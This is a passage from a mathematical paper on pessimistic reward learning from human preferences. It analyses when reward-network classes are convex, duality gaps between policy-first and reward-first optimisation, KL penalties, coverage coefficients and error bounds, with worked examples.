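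The theorem as stated does not cover reward models for language, which are transformers that read sequences of tokens. Step 3 still works for them because it requires only that scores be locally Lipschitz in the weights. It also applies directly to R. If R is convex, it must lie in a flat space of dimension at most D, since otherwise its scores at some D + 1 inputs would fill a positive volume. Linear rewards on fixed features meet this condition. A transformer with ten billion trainable weights would meet it only if the scores of some ten billion responses determined all other scores through linear formulas that hold for every setting of the weights. There are far more than ten billion three-token responses alone. This does not prove that transformer reward classes are non-convex, but it is very unlikely that such formulas exist. The argument does not work when there are few inputs and many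 weights, because a network that can fit any scores on all the relevant inputs can represent the same rewards as a table.

### Holes of any size, and bounded weights

Petersen and colleagues show that, for every distance ε, however large, some average of networks with a fixed architecture lies farther than ε from every network with that architecture. This matters because developers fit reward models only approximately, so approximate convexity might otherwise be enough. The result holds if the activation is continuous, is not a polynomial, has a nonzero slope somewhere, and does not let the fixed architecture approximate every continuous function. They verify the last condition for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, among others, and expect it to hold for softplus and arctan.

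Scaling can enlarge any gap between the class and an average of its members. Across the three lengths, every one-neuron network is at least 1/4 away from |x|/2, the average of the two original networks, because one neuron cannot score both extremes near 1/2 and the middle near 0. If both original networks are multiplied by ten, they remain in the class, but their average is at least 2.5 away from every member.

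Reward models in the game have bounded scores, so they can't be scaled up without limit. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no hole is wider than 1, and the theorem about neighbourhoods doesn't estimate the holes' width. Bounding the weights has a similar effect, but it doesn't make the class convex, because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) need no weight larger than 1 and the volume argument for R works with or without a bound on the weights.

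Bounded weights are still worth having for the sake of compactness, because without it the adversary may have no worst reward to choose. Petersen and colleagues showed that for most common activations a sequence of networks can converge uniformly to a function that no network of that size computes. They proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are an exception and conjectured the same for deeper ones. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, disproved the conjecture with a network that has two inputs and hidden layers of three and two neurons. Claude Opus 5.5 found the counterexample in a search that Lindsey directed. Its second layer computes

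f_M = ReLU(M g₀ + h₁) − ReLU(M g₀ + h₂),

where g₀, h₁ and h₂ are combinations of the first-layer neurons and g₀ is never negative. As M grows, the large term cancels wherever g₀ is positive and leaves h₁ − h₂. Where g₀ is zero, ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) remains. The limit is a perfectly ordinary piecewise-linear function, but three and two neurons cannot assemble it, and networks that approach it need ever larger weights. An adversary with unbounded weights could in the same way approach its lowest payoff and never reach it. Bounding the scores does not prevent this, since the scores of f_M converge on any bounded region while its weights diverge. Bounding the weights does.

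### The likelihood threshold

The likelihood threshold is a convex constraint, so when F is convex, the functions in F that meet the threshold also form a convex set. But when F is not convex, the threshold can remove the part that connected the rest, leaving a disconnected set.

Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one in which a long response beat a medium one and one in which a short response beat a medium one. In the one-neuron class with scores between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) fits the first comparison and gives the second a probability of 1/2, for a total log-likelihood of −1.01. ReLU(−x) does the reverse, and no one-neuron network does better. The average of the two, |x|/2, fits both comparisons moderately well and reaches −0.95, but it is not in the class.

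With the slack at 0.2, as in the earlier example with responses a, b and c, R contains networks that score long responses at least 0.40 above medium ones and networks that score short responses at least 0.40 above medium ones. No continuous path within R connects the two groups, because a score that rises with length can turn continuously into one that falls with length only by becoming level across all three lengths. A level score has a log-likelihood of −1.39, well below the threshold. (Petersen and Zech set a version of this as an exercise on bad valleys in the loss.) The two groups rank long and short responses in opposite orders, and this is the only pair that nobody compared.

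This disagreement produces a duality gap. Suppose the baseline always gives a medium response and there is no KL penalty. If the policy is chosen first, the best choice is an even split between short and long responses, which guarantees 0.20. If the reward is chosen first, it must put one of the two extremes at least 0.40 above medium, and the best policy then always gives that extreme and earns 0.40. The average of the two rewards at the threshold puts both extremes 0.20 above medium and would close the gap, but it is not in the class.

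Data like these can arise even when the true reward is in the class. If the true reward were ReLU(x), short and medium responses would get equal rewards, so the second comparison would come out this way half the time.

Real version spaces also contain models that disagree away from the data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, reports that 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but gave diverging scores on unfamiliar data. Models that started from different pretraining runs agreed least. This is good evidence that R is wide, but it leaves open whether R is convex, because a convex set can also be wide.

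### Weaker conditions than convexity

Fan's theorem asks only that R be convex-like, so that some r₃ in R can stand in for each average of two rewards. Suppose there is one prompt, the likelihood threshold is a hard limit, and the baseline always gives the response y₀. The policies include one that always gives y, for each possible y, so the condition becomes

r₃(y) − r₃(y₀) ≤ t[r₁(y) − r₁(y₀)] + (1 − t)[r₂(y) − r₂(y₀)] for every response y.

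After we set every reward to zero at y₀, r₃ must not exceed the average anywhere. This condition is easier to satisfy than the one for a baseline that can produce every response, which requires r₃ to equal the average up to a shift. The easier condition matters in practice because the baseline in Liu and colleagues' experiments often has only one response per prompt. Counting dimensions does not rule out such an r₃, because the functions that lie below a given average form a large region, and the curved surface of reward functions that the networks can represent may well pass through it.

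In the length example, some averages pass. For example, the average of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is 0.5 for both long and short responses, and R contains a network that is nowhere higher than this average, since it scores long responses 0.45 and short and medium ones 0. The average of the two rewards at the threshold fails. It scores long and short responses 0.20 above medium ones, so r₃ would have to keep both within 0.20 of medium. A one-neuron network that does this can score only one of them above medium, and its log-likelihood is at most −1.29, which is below the threshold of −1.21.

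The failure occurs because the data prevent the adversary from lowering the scores of long and short responses together, and the architecture prevents it from dividing the required lead between them. Where people have compared no responses and the network can lower each score independently, the condition holds easily, as it did for response c. A developer would need to check the condition for every pair of rewards in R, and there is no reason to expect a trained architecture to satisfy it by chance.

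Other minimax theorems replace convexity with a different kind of assumption. Ricceri (2018), in *Minimax theorems in a fully non-convex setting*, recalls an earlier result that assumes a unique global minimum, which in the reward game means that each policy has a single worst reward. To see why uniqueness helps, suppose R and the set of policies are compact, and let π̂ be the pessimistic policy and r̂ its only worst reward. If another policy π did better than π̂ against r̂, moving π̂ slightly toward π would raise its value under r̂ and under all rewards close to r̂. The remaining rewards in R already give π̂ a strictly higher value than r̂ does, so a small enough move would not make any of them the new worst case. The lowest value would therefore rise, which contradicts the choice of π̂. Hence π̂ is a best response to r̂, and the pair is a saddle point.

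A gap therefore requires at least two rewards to tie as the worst for the pessimistic policy. We should expect such ties because max-min optimisation lowers the policy's value under one reward to raise it under the worst one, until a second reward becomes just as bad. The even split between short and long responses is an example.

### Low-loss paths

The length example had two disconnected groups of rewards, but large networks seem to be better connected. Researchers call a trained network with low loss a mode, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) defines mode connectivity as the existence of a continuous path of low loss between two independently trained modes. *Model Merging* (2026) reviews experiments in which training and test loss stayed almost constant along such paths, but stresses that no general theorem covers arbitrary deep networks. Some of the experimental evidence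 may be weaker than it looks. According to *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), a public training script for finding these paths reuses its random seed by default, so two runs produce nearly identical weights.

*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) proves a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, bounded first-layer weights and a penalty on the output weights. Any two such networks whose loss is below a given level are joined by a path along which the loss exceeds that level by at most a constant times m^(−1/(n−1)), where m is the width and n ≥ 2 is the number of inputs. The result covers the logistic loss on a single output, which is close to the Bradley-Terry loss, except that Bradley-Terry uses the difference between two outputs. In the paper's main experiment, which tested 720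 pairs of trained networks, the best path between each pair raised the loss by at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The guarantee is weak for networks with many inputs, since halving the bound for a network with a thousand inputs would take 2⁹⁹⁹ times as many neurons.

Suppose R is connected. Some of the connecting paths don't help the adversary, because they change the weights without changing the reward function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains how continuous symmetries join minima into connected sets of constant loss. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weight is one such symmetry. The adversary gains only from paths that pass through new reward functions, and only from some of those.

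The condition that Zeng and colleagues place on policies shows which ones. Applied to rewards, it requires a path from r₁ to r₂ on which every reward q satisfies

V(π, q) ≤ max{ V(π, r₁), V(π, r₂) } for every policy π.

For one prompt with finitely many responses, let q̃, r̃₁ and r̃₂ be the rewards q, r₁ and r₂, each minus its average under the baseline.

1. The larger of two numbers is the highest of their weighted averages. So for every π there is a t between 0 and 1 for which the expected value of q̃ − t r̃₁ − (1 − t) r̃₂ under π is at most 0.
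2. That expectation is linear in π and linear in t, and both range over convex, compact sets. By von Neumann's theorem, a single t works for every π.
3. The policies include one that always gives y, for each y. So q̃(y) ≤ t r̃₁(y) + (1 − t) r̃₂(y) for every response y.

Every reward on the path must therefore lie below some weighted average of the endpoints, with weight t on the starting reward, at all responses at once. At the start of the path t = 1 works, and at the end t = 0 works. Because the path is continuous, every t in between works somewhere along it. The pair of endpoints then satisfies Fan's condition, so such a path gives the adversary no more than being convex-like would.

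A path between two reward models can have low loss without its rewards lying below the averages of its endpoints. Suppose the length model has two neurons and the same two comparisons. The path starts at ReLU(x), gradually raises the score of short responses until the network computes |x|, and then lowers the score of long responses until it computes ReLU(−x). The average loss per comparison starts at 0.50, falls to 0.31 at |x| and returns to 0.50, so it never exceeds its value at the endpoints. But |x| gives a full point to both extremes of length, while any average of the endpoints divides one point between them. If R consisted of this path alone, the policy-first value would be 1/2 and the reward-first value would be 1, the same as if R contained only the two endpoints.

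The effect of a better fit depends on the baseline. In this example the baseline is the medium response, which lost both comparisons, so a better fit raises the other scores relative to it. If the baseline were the winning response, a better fit would lower the scores of the losing responses, which helps the adversary. In both cases the loss does not control the scores of responses that nobody compared, and those scores matter most for reward hacking. Ricceri describes another connectedness theorem that allows the path to differ from policy to policy. It requires the rewards that hold a given policy below a given value to form a connected set, which is again a condition on values. It also assumes that the other player picks a number from an interval, but a policy over three or more responses cannot be described by a single number.

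Paths do help when averaging two networks' weights gives nearly the same function as averaging their outputs. *Rewarded soups* (2023) derives this for networks with similar weights by approximating each network as linear in its weights. A version space restricted to a small neighbourhood of one fine-tuned model is therefore nearly convex, but it excludes every reward model that training from another starting point might have produced.

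Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found something similar for independently trained image classifiers that were 16 to 32 times their usual width. Averaging the weights of two such networks with L layers gave outputs close to 2^(1−L) times the average of the two networks' outputs. Although this factor doesn't change which label a classifier chooses, it does change a reward model's likelihood. With four layers, the merged model would shrink every reward difference to an eighth of what it should be and predict preference probabilities near 50%. Multiplying the output layer by eight would correct this. The effect also depended on low-rank weight matrices, and it disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay that keeps the rank low.

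## How far apart can the two values be?

When the likelihood threshold is a hard limit, the duality gap equals the lowest V* the adversary can reach with one network from R, minus the lowest V* it could reach if weighted averages of those networks were also allowed.

### The gap as a difference of two minima

Take any rewards r₁, …, r_k in R and any weights tᵢ that are non-negative and sum to one. Because V is linear in the reward apart from the KL charge, every policy π satisfies

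V(π, Σ tᵢ rᵢ) = Σ tᵢ V(π, rᵢ) ≥ minᵢ V(π, rᵢ).

An average of rewards is never worse for the policy than the worst reward that went into it. An adversary who moves second therefore gains nothing from being allowed averages, and we may replace R by its convex hull, conv R, without changing the policy-first value. The hull is convex, so Sion's theorem lets us swap the order there. If R is compact and each prompt has finitely many responses, this gives

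max_π min_{r∈R} V(π, r) = max_π min_{r∈conv R} V(π, r) = min_{r∈conv R} V*(r) ≤ min_{r∈R} V*(r).

The right-hand end is the reward-first value, so

duality gap = min_{r∈R} V*(r) − min_{r∈conv R} V*(r).

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) derives the same chain for multi-step decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities. The return is not linear in those probabilities, so replacing the set with its hull needs a separate argument. The return is linear in the rewards, and for uncertain rewards both that paper and *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) prove that the order of moves makes no difference when the set of rewards is convex and compact. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) treats replacing a set with its hull as a standard simplification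 of linear problems. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a game in which both players choose neural networks has a value once each player may choose from the hull of its own class.

The policy-first value depends on R only through its convex hull, so nonconvexity can raise only the reward-first value. It does this by removing averages of rewards in R that an adversary moving first could otherwise choose. The gap is zero exactly when some minimiser of V* over the hull lies in R. With a KL penalty, this minimiser is unique up to shifts that raise all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, because V* is strictly convex apart from those shifts.

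The formula also bounds the gap. Let r̄ be a minimiser over the hull, let r be any reward in R, and write d = r − r̄. Changing the reward from r̄ to r changes a policy's value by the average of d under the policy minus its average under the baseline. With one prompt, this gives

duality gap ≤ (largest d over all responses) − (average d under the baseline).

A version space that comes close to containing r̄ therefore has a small gap, whatever its shape elsewhere. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) similarly relates the duality gap to the distance between a set and its hull, for optimisation problems that split into many separate terms. In those problems the set is a sum of many smaller sets, which is nearly convex by the Shapley–Folkman lemma. A version space is not such a sum, because one network scores every response.

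### Two rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Consider a reward network with two hidden neurons,

r_w(x) = ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−w·x) = |w·x|,

where x is a pair of features describing a response and w = (w₁, w₂) is a pair of weights. There is one prompt with five possible responses, and the true reward has w = (1, 1). The table gives its scores, those of the "mirror" reward with w = (1, −1), and the average of the two.

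| Response | Features | True reward | Mirror reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| m | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose people compare only e₁ with o and e₂ with o. Every network in the class scores o at 0, so these comparisons reveal r(e₁) = |w₁| and r(e₂) = |w₂|. As data accumulate, the win rates approach 73% and both absolute values approach 1. The signs stay unknown, but flipping both leaves the function unchanged, so R shrinks to two functions, the true reward and its mirror.

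Suppose the baseline always answers o, so a policy's value is its expected reward, and ignore the KL penalty for now. If the reward is chosen first, the adversary must choose one of the two functions. The policy then answers p or m, whichever scores 2, so the reward-first value is 2.

For the policy-first value we can follow Grand-Clément, who notes that with finitely many candidate rewards the problem is a linear program. We maximise a number v subject to one constraint per reward:

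v ≤ π(e₁) + π(e₂) + 2π(p) and v ≤ π(e₁) + π(e₂) + 2π(m).

Adding the constraints and halving gives v ≤ π(e₁) + π(e₂) + π(p) + π(m), which is at most 1. A policy that always answers e₁ reaches 1, as does one that splits evenly between p and m. The policy-first value is therefore 1, and the gap is also 1.

The hull formula gives the same answer. The average of the two rewards scores every response except o at 1, so its V* is 1. No network in the class can represent this average, because scoring p and m equally requires |w₁ + w₂| = |w₁ − w₂|. That forces one of the weights to be zero, and then e₁ or e₂ would score 0. The adversary who moves first would prefer a reward that scores p and m equally, but has to favour one of them. Either choice gives the adversary the same value, although a policy that follows the mirror and answers m earns a true reward of 0.

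### More data can widen the gap

With finite data, R also contains networks whose weights are somewhat inaccurate. Suppose e₁ and e₂ have the same record against o, and let t be the lowest score that the threshold allows them to share. The adversary's best single network has |w₁| = |w₂| = t, which gives p or m a score of 2t. When the adversary averages that network with its mirror, every response scores at most t. The reward-first value is therefore 2t and the policy-first value is t, so the gap is t.

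If e₁ and e₂ have each beaten o in 73 of 100 comparisons and the slack in the log-likelihood is 2, then t is about 0.68. With the same slack and 7,311 wins each in 10,000 comparisons, t is about 0.97. The gap grows toward 1 as data accumulate. When data are scarce, the adversary can understate the scores of e₁ and e₂, which lowers the reward-first value by twice as much as the policy-first value.

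Different comparisons would close the gap. Recovering w from values of |w·x| is known as phase retrieval, because some imaging instruments record only a signal's magnitude. *Saving phase* (Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues, 2013) gives the condition under which the magnitudes determine w up to an overall sign. However we divide the measured vectors x into two groups, at least one group must span the whole space. The vectors e₁ and e₂ fail this condition, because putting one in each group means neither group spans the plane. Adding p is enough, because one group must then contain two vectors that point in different directions. Comparing p with o would therefore eventually rule out the mirror reward. Comparing p with m would be quicker, since each win for p lowers the mirror's log-likelihood by 2 relative to the true reward's.

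The gap can be seen as the value lost by not having that information. In an example by Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the round before, a policy that never sees its rewards can secure an expected total of 5, while the reward-first value is 10. A policy that does see them can try an action at random, learn which is better after one round, and expect 9.5. A language model trained against a fixed set of comparisons is like the agent that never sees its rewards.

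The gap can also cover nearly the whole range of scores. Suppose the responses have M features instead of two, and the data compare only single-feature responses with o. The data then fix the absolute value of each weight at 1 but leave the signs free, which allows 2^(M−1) different rewards. Suppose also that the policy can answer with any combination of +1 and −1 features, as p and m did for M = 2. If the adversary chooses a reward first, the policy can match its signs and score M. A policy that moves first can do no better than choose among the combinations at random. Its expected reward is then the average distance from the starting point after M random steps of +1 or −1, which grows like √(2M/π).

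| Features M | Reward-first value | Policy-first value | Gap as a share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.46 | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 7.96 | 92% |

The share can't exceed 100%, because a policy that copies the baseline always scores 0 and no reward in R gives any response a score above M.

This family is an extreme case, since its data never show two features together. *On Conditions for Uniqueness in Sparse Phase Retrieval* (2013) shows that determining w up to sign takes at least 2M − 1 magnitudes, and that 2M − 1 randomly drawn vectors suffice with probability 1. Real responses usually differ in many features at once, so ordinary preference data would resolve this ambiguity quickly. A deep network could have ambiguities that are harder to spot, but the same formula would apply, and the gap would still depend on whether the adversary can average the competing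 rewards inside the class.

### The effect of the KL penalty

Return to five responses and two rewards, and charge the policy β times its KL divergence from a reference policy that gives each response a probability of 1/5. The baseline still answers o, so V*(r) = β log[(1/5) Σ_y e^(r(y)/β)]. For the true reward and its mirror alike, this is

reward-first value = β log[(2 + 2e^(1/β) + e^(2/β))/5].

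The hull of the two rewards is the line segment between them. V* is convex and takes the same value at both ends, and exchanging p and m maps the segment onto itself, so the minimum is at the midpoint. That gives

policy-first value = β log[(1 + 4e^(1/β))/5].

| β | Reward-first value | Policy-first value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.839 | 0.978 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 1.087 | 0.865 | 0.222 |
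| 10 | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.020 |

When β is small, the penalty barely changes the game. The penalty is about β log 5 if the policy concentrates on the one response that scores 2, and about β log(5/4) if it spreads over the four responses that score 1 under the average reward. The gap is therefore close to 1 − β log 4.

When β is large, the policy stays near the reference and can exploit little of what distinguishes one response from another. Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

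V*(r) ≈ (mean of r) + (variance of r)/(2β) − (mean of r under the baseline),

where the first mean and the variance are taken over responses drawn from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues use the same expansion for the scores that different reward models give to one response. Here the spread is across responses under one reward model.

An adversary facing a heavily penalised policy thus wants a low mean first and a low variance second. The true reward, its mirror and their average all have a mean of 0.8. The variance is 0.56 for the true reward and for the mirror, but only 0.16 for the average, because averaging flattens the difference between p and m. So

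duality gap ≈ (0.56 − 0.16)/(2β) = 0.2/β.

At β = 10 this gives 0.020, which matches the table. At β = 1 it gives 0.200 instead of 0.222, and at β = 0.1 it gives 2, which is larger than the gap can be in this game.

The gap shrinks this slowly only because the two rewards have the same mean under the reference policy. Suppose instead that the reference policy is twice as likely to answer p as m, with the other three probabilities still 1/5. The mirror then has the lower mean, and it is the worst reward in R for any policy that answers p at least as often as m. The best response to the mirror multiplies the odds of m against p by e^(2/β), so it still answers p at least as often as m if e^(2/β) ≤ 2, which means β ≥ 2/log 2, or about 2.89. For these β, the mirror and its best response form a saddle point, and the gap is zero. At β = 1 the gap is about 0.094, less than half the gap with the uniform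 reference.

The same argument applies to any finite R in which one reward is worse than all the others for the reference policy. With a large enough β, every best response is close to the reference policy, so the same reward is still the worst for each of them. A strong KL penalty can therefore remove a gap created by the shape of the reward class, but it leaves the policy almost unchanged from the reference.

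By contrast, Liu and colleagues set β = 1/√N in their theoretical guarantee for the policy-first problem, where N is the number of comparisons. This makes β 0.1 for a hundred comparisons and 0.01 for ten thousand. At β = 0.01, the gap between the two rewards is 0.986.

Another adversary could take the lowest score for each response separately. It could then score both p and m at 0, which neither reward in R nor any average of them does. At β = 1, the value against this adversary is 0.523 in either order, well below the policy-first value of 0.865 with R. Letting the adversary average rewards does not lower the value for a policy that moves first, but letting it choose each score independently can lower that value considerably. Gadot and colleagues find a similar loss in multi-step problems. The usual step-by-step method for robust planning in effect lets the adversary choose the reward separately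 in each state, which can make the resulting policy overly conservative.

### When the adversary pays for a poor fit

The hull formula doesn't carry over directly to the penalised game, where the penalty λL(r) replaces the hard threshold, because the data loss L is not linear in r. Gorissen and colleagues say that a set can be replaced by its hull, but they likewise note that this can fail if the problem is nonlinear in the uncertain quantities.

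The adversary can combine two rewards r₁ and r₂ in two ways. It can draw one at random, using r₁ with probability t and r₂ otherwise, for an average loss of tL(r₁) + (1 − t)L(r₂). Or it can use the single function r̄ = t r₁ + (1 − t) r₂, if that function is available, for a loss of L(r̄). Every policy has the same expected reward either way. But L is convex, so the loss of the single function is no higher than the average loss of the random draw, and it is lower whenever r₁ and r₂ disagree about a pair in the data.

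Only the random draw leaves the policy-first value unchanged. An adversary who moves second can always replace a draw with the best reward in it, so

policy-first value = min over random draws from F of [ V*(average reward) + λ × (average loss) ].

The duality gap is the minimum of V*(r) + λL(r) over single rewards in F, minus the policy-first value. Enlarging F to conv F and penalizing each averaged reward by its own loss may lower the policy-first value too. Under a hard limit on R, the enlargement could not lower that value.

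In the length example, choosing ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x) with equal probability gives an expected loss of 0.503 per comparison, while their average, |x|/2, gives 0.474. With λ = 10, the average would make the payoff 0.29 lower than the random choice would, whatever the policy. Gidel and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator network learns to tell real images from generated ones. Averaging the outputs of several discriminators does at least as well for the discriminator player as picking one at random.

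In the five-response game, the true reward and its mirror make identical predictions about every pair that people compared, so averaging them saves nothing. The penalty affects the gap in another way, by letting the adversary trade fit for lower scores. Suppose that data are unlimited, that the two pairs appear equally often, and that there is no KL penalty. If |w₁| = |w₂| = t, the loss per comparison is

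h(t) = −0.731 log σ(t) − 0.269 log σ(−t),

which is lowest at t = 1. The two values are then

policy-first value = min_t [ t + λh(t) ] and reward-first value = min_t [ 2t + λh(t) ].

An adversary who moves first has more reason to shrink the weights, since each unit of t gives the policy two points instead of one. At λ = 20 it chooses t ≈ 0.54, compared with 0.76 when the policy moves first, and the gap is about 0.65. Raising λ penalises a poor fit more heavily and moves the gap back toward 1. In the guarantee by Liu and colleagues, the weight of the loss relative to the value grows roughly like √N, so the penalised gap also approaches 1 with more comparisons of the same two pairs.

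## What does each order of moves guarantee about the trained policy?

The duality gap is the difference between the values of two games, but a developer deploys a policy. Let π̂ be the policy that solves the policy-first problem, r̂ the reward that solves the reward-first problem, and π_r̂ the best response to r̂. The returns of π̂ and π_r̂ under the true reward r* are what matter in practice.

### A floor under the policy-first policy

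Suppose that R contains r*, and leave out the KL penalty for now. Let π be any policy we want π̂ to match, such as the best policy under r*.

1. The adversary minimises over a set that includes r*, so V(π̂, r*) ≥ min_{r∈R} V(π̂, r).
2. No policy has a higher worst-case value than π̂, so min_{r∈R} V(π̂, r) ≥ min_{r∈R} V(π, r).
3. Combining these and subtracting from V(π, r*) gives

V(π, r*) − V(π̂, r*) ≤ V(π, r*) − min_{r∈R} V(π, r) = max_{r∈R} [V(π, r*) − V(π, r)].

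The right-hand side is the most by which any reward in R understates the value of π, and it does not depend on π̂. So π̂ is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose value the data bound tightly from below, including the best policy if it is one of these.

The bound requires no data for a policy that copies the baseline. Such a policy has value 0 under every reward, so the right-hand side is 0 and π̂ earns at least as much true reward as the baseline. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced the dataset's responses as the baseline.

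The argument doesn't average rewards, so it holds even if R consists of two isolated functions. It doesn't average policies either. If a network can express only some policies, π̂ is compared with the others that the network can express.

Small errors in training or in the reward set R also loosen the bound on the loss only slightly. If training stops at a policy whose worst-case value is ε below the highest possible, the bound grows by ε. If R lacks r* but contains a reward within ε of it on every response, the bound grows by 2ε. The bound does not grow if r* is a weighted average of rewards in R, because a policy's value under the average is at least its worst-case value over R.

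With a KL penalty, the same steps bound the penalised values, so the true reward of π̂ can fall below that of π by at most an additional β KL(π, π_ref).

### Coverage

To turn this bound into a rate, we need to know how far a reward that fits the data can understate π. For a pair of responses y and y′ to the same prompt, let

e_r(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

be the error that r makes about their difference. Zhan and colleagues define the coverage coefficient C(π) as the largest value, over all r in F, of

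(average of e_r with y from π and y′ from the baseline) / √(average of e_r² over the pairs in the data distribution),

or 0 if that is negative. The numerator is V(π, r*) − V(π, r), the amount by which r understates π. The denominator is the typical size of the error on pairs like those that people compared. If C(π) is 3, a reward that is off by 0.1 on such pairs can understate π by at most 0.3.

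The five-response game, with its true and mirror rewards, shows what the coefficient measures. Suppose the data compare e₁ with o and e₂ with o equally often.

- The policy that always answers e₁ has C = √2, because a reward can err about e₁ and be right about e₂, which halves the average squared error.
- The policy that always answers p has no finite coefficient. The mirror reward makes no error on the data and understates p by 2.
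- An even split between p and m has C = 1. Any network in the class gives this policy the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|, and the data determine both.

The trained policy is therefore guaranteed a true reward near 1, but not the 2 that p would earn. This matches the policy-first value of 1 in that game.

The third case also affects how we read evidence about coverage in language models. When the baseline is one of the two distributions that produced the data, Zhan and colleagues show that C(π) is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under the other distribution. These ratios are very large for long texts. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an RLHF run in which the average ratio between the trained and initial models exceeded e²⁵, or about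 72 billion. Ye, Xiong and colleagues also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models with 7 and 2 billion parameters. They conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

This is strong evidence that density ratios are useless as a bound, but weaker evidence about the coefficient C. The even split between p and m gives all its probability to responses that never appear in the data, so its density ratio is infinite, yet C is 1. A reward class that generalises well can cover a policy even if its exact responses were never compared. But nobody has a good way to compute C for a transformer, so we don't know whether real reward models generalise this well.

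Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues consider a response that makes up a fraction 1/C of the data and whose reward is either slightly higher or slightly lower than the alternative's. Only about N/C of the N comparisons involve this response, so no method can reliably detect a reward difference smaller than about √(C/N). Every method therefore loses about that much reward in one of the two cases.

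They also prove that data containing each part of a good response does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose responses have two tokens, each either a or b, and people compare only "ab" with "ba". One reward gives 1 for each a and 0 for each b, and the other reverses these values. Both rewards score both observed responses at 1, so the data cannot distinguish the rewards, even though every token has appeared in every position. The best response scores 2, and it is "aa" under one reward and "bb" under the other. Since the two rewards of any response add up to 2, every policy falls at least 1 short of the best under one of them.

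### Two convergence rates

Zhan and colleagues assume that F contains r*, that all scores lie between 0 and some bound B, and that the class has a finite bracketing number K. This number counts the pairs of upper and lower functions needed to enclose every reward model's predicted preferences to within 1/N. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π, r*) − V(π̂, r*) ≤ κ C(π) √(c log(K/δ)/N),

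where c is a universal constant and κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the link function between −B and B. For the logistic function, κ = e^B + 2 + e^(−B), which is about 5 when B = 1 and about 150 when B = 5. It is large because two rewards that both predict near-certain preferences can differ greatly in their scores.

The proof first shows that R contains r* with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed reward r, take the ratio of the probability that r assigns to the observed choices to the probability that r* assigns to them. This ratio has expectation 1, because the true probabilities cancel the denominator. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. With K candidate rewards, the probability that any of them has a log-likelihood more than log(K/δ) above that of r* is therefore at most δ, so a slack of log(K/δ) is enough to keep r* in R. Brackets extend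 the argument to infinite classes.

The proof then shows that every member of R predicts nearly the same preferences as r* on the data distribution, with an average squared error of order log(K/δ)/N. Dividing by the slope of the link function converts errors in probabilities into errors in reward differences, which introduces κ. The coverage coefficient is then used to bound these errors under π, and the three steps above finish the proof. The proof depends on the reward class only through its size, its bounds, the coverage coefficient and the assumption that it contains r*.

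Liu and colleagues prove a similar rate for the penalised game, where the argument gives

V(π, r*) − V(π̂, r*) ≤ max_{r∈F} { V(π, r*) − V(π, r) − λ[L(r) − L(r*)] }.

Let Δ be the typical error of r on the data pairs. Understating π gains the adversary at most C(π)Δ. The worse fit costs it at least 2λΔ²/(1 + e^B)⁴, apart from a sampling error of order λ log(K/δ)/N. The gain is linear in Δ and the cost is quadratic, so the adversary's best choice has a finite Δ, and its net gain is at most C(π)²(1 + e^B)⁴/(8λ). Setting λ proportional to √N balances this against the sampling error. With β = 1/√N, the loss in true reward is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

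[ √6 (1 + e^B)² (C(π)² + 1) √log(K/δ) + 4 KL(π, π_ref) ] / (4√N),

where K is now a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F to within 1/(6(1 + e^B)N). The coefficient appears squared because λ does not depend on it. A developer who knew C(π) could scale λ with it and recover a linear dependence.

The proof above does not use the assumption that the reward class is convex-like. Liu and colleagues make that assumption elsewhere in the paper to transfer the guarantee to the reward-first policy. Ye and colleagues also prove a policy-first guarantee of order 1/√N for a finite class of preference models, which is never convex if it has more than one member.

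The rates are correct, but the constants are large. If C(π) = 1, log(K/δ) = 10, the KL divergence is 1 and scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound of Liu and colleagues is about 55/√N, so it falls below the full range of the reward only after about 3,000 comparisons. With scores between 0 and 5, this takes about 300 million comparisons.

Large networks require even more slack. If we cover a class with D bounded weights by a fine grid of weights, log K grows roughly like D log N. For ten billion weights and a million comparisons, the required slack would then exceed ten billion, but the log-likelihood of a reward that treats every comparison as a coin flip is only 693,000 below that of a perfect fit. R would therefore include that reward and nearly everything else in F. Developers have to choose a much smaller slack and rely on r* being in R without a proof that it is.

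### The reward-first policy has no such floor

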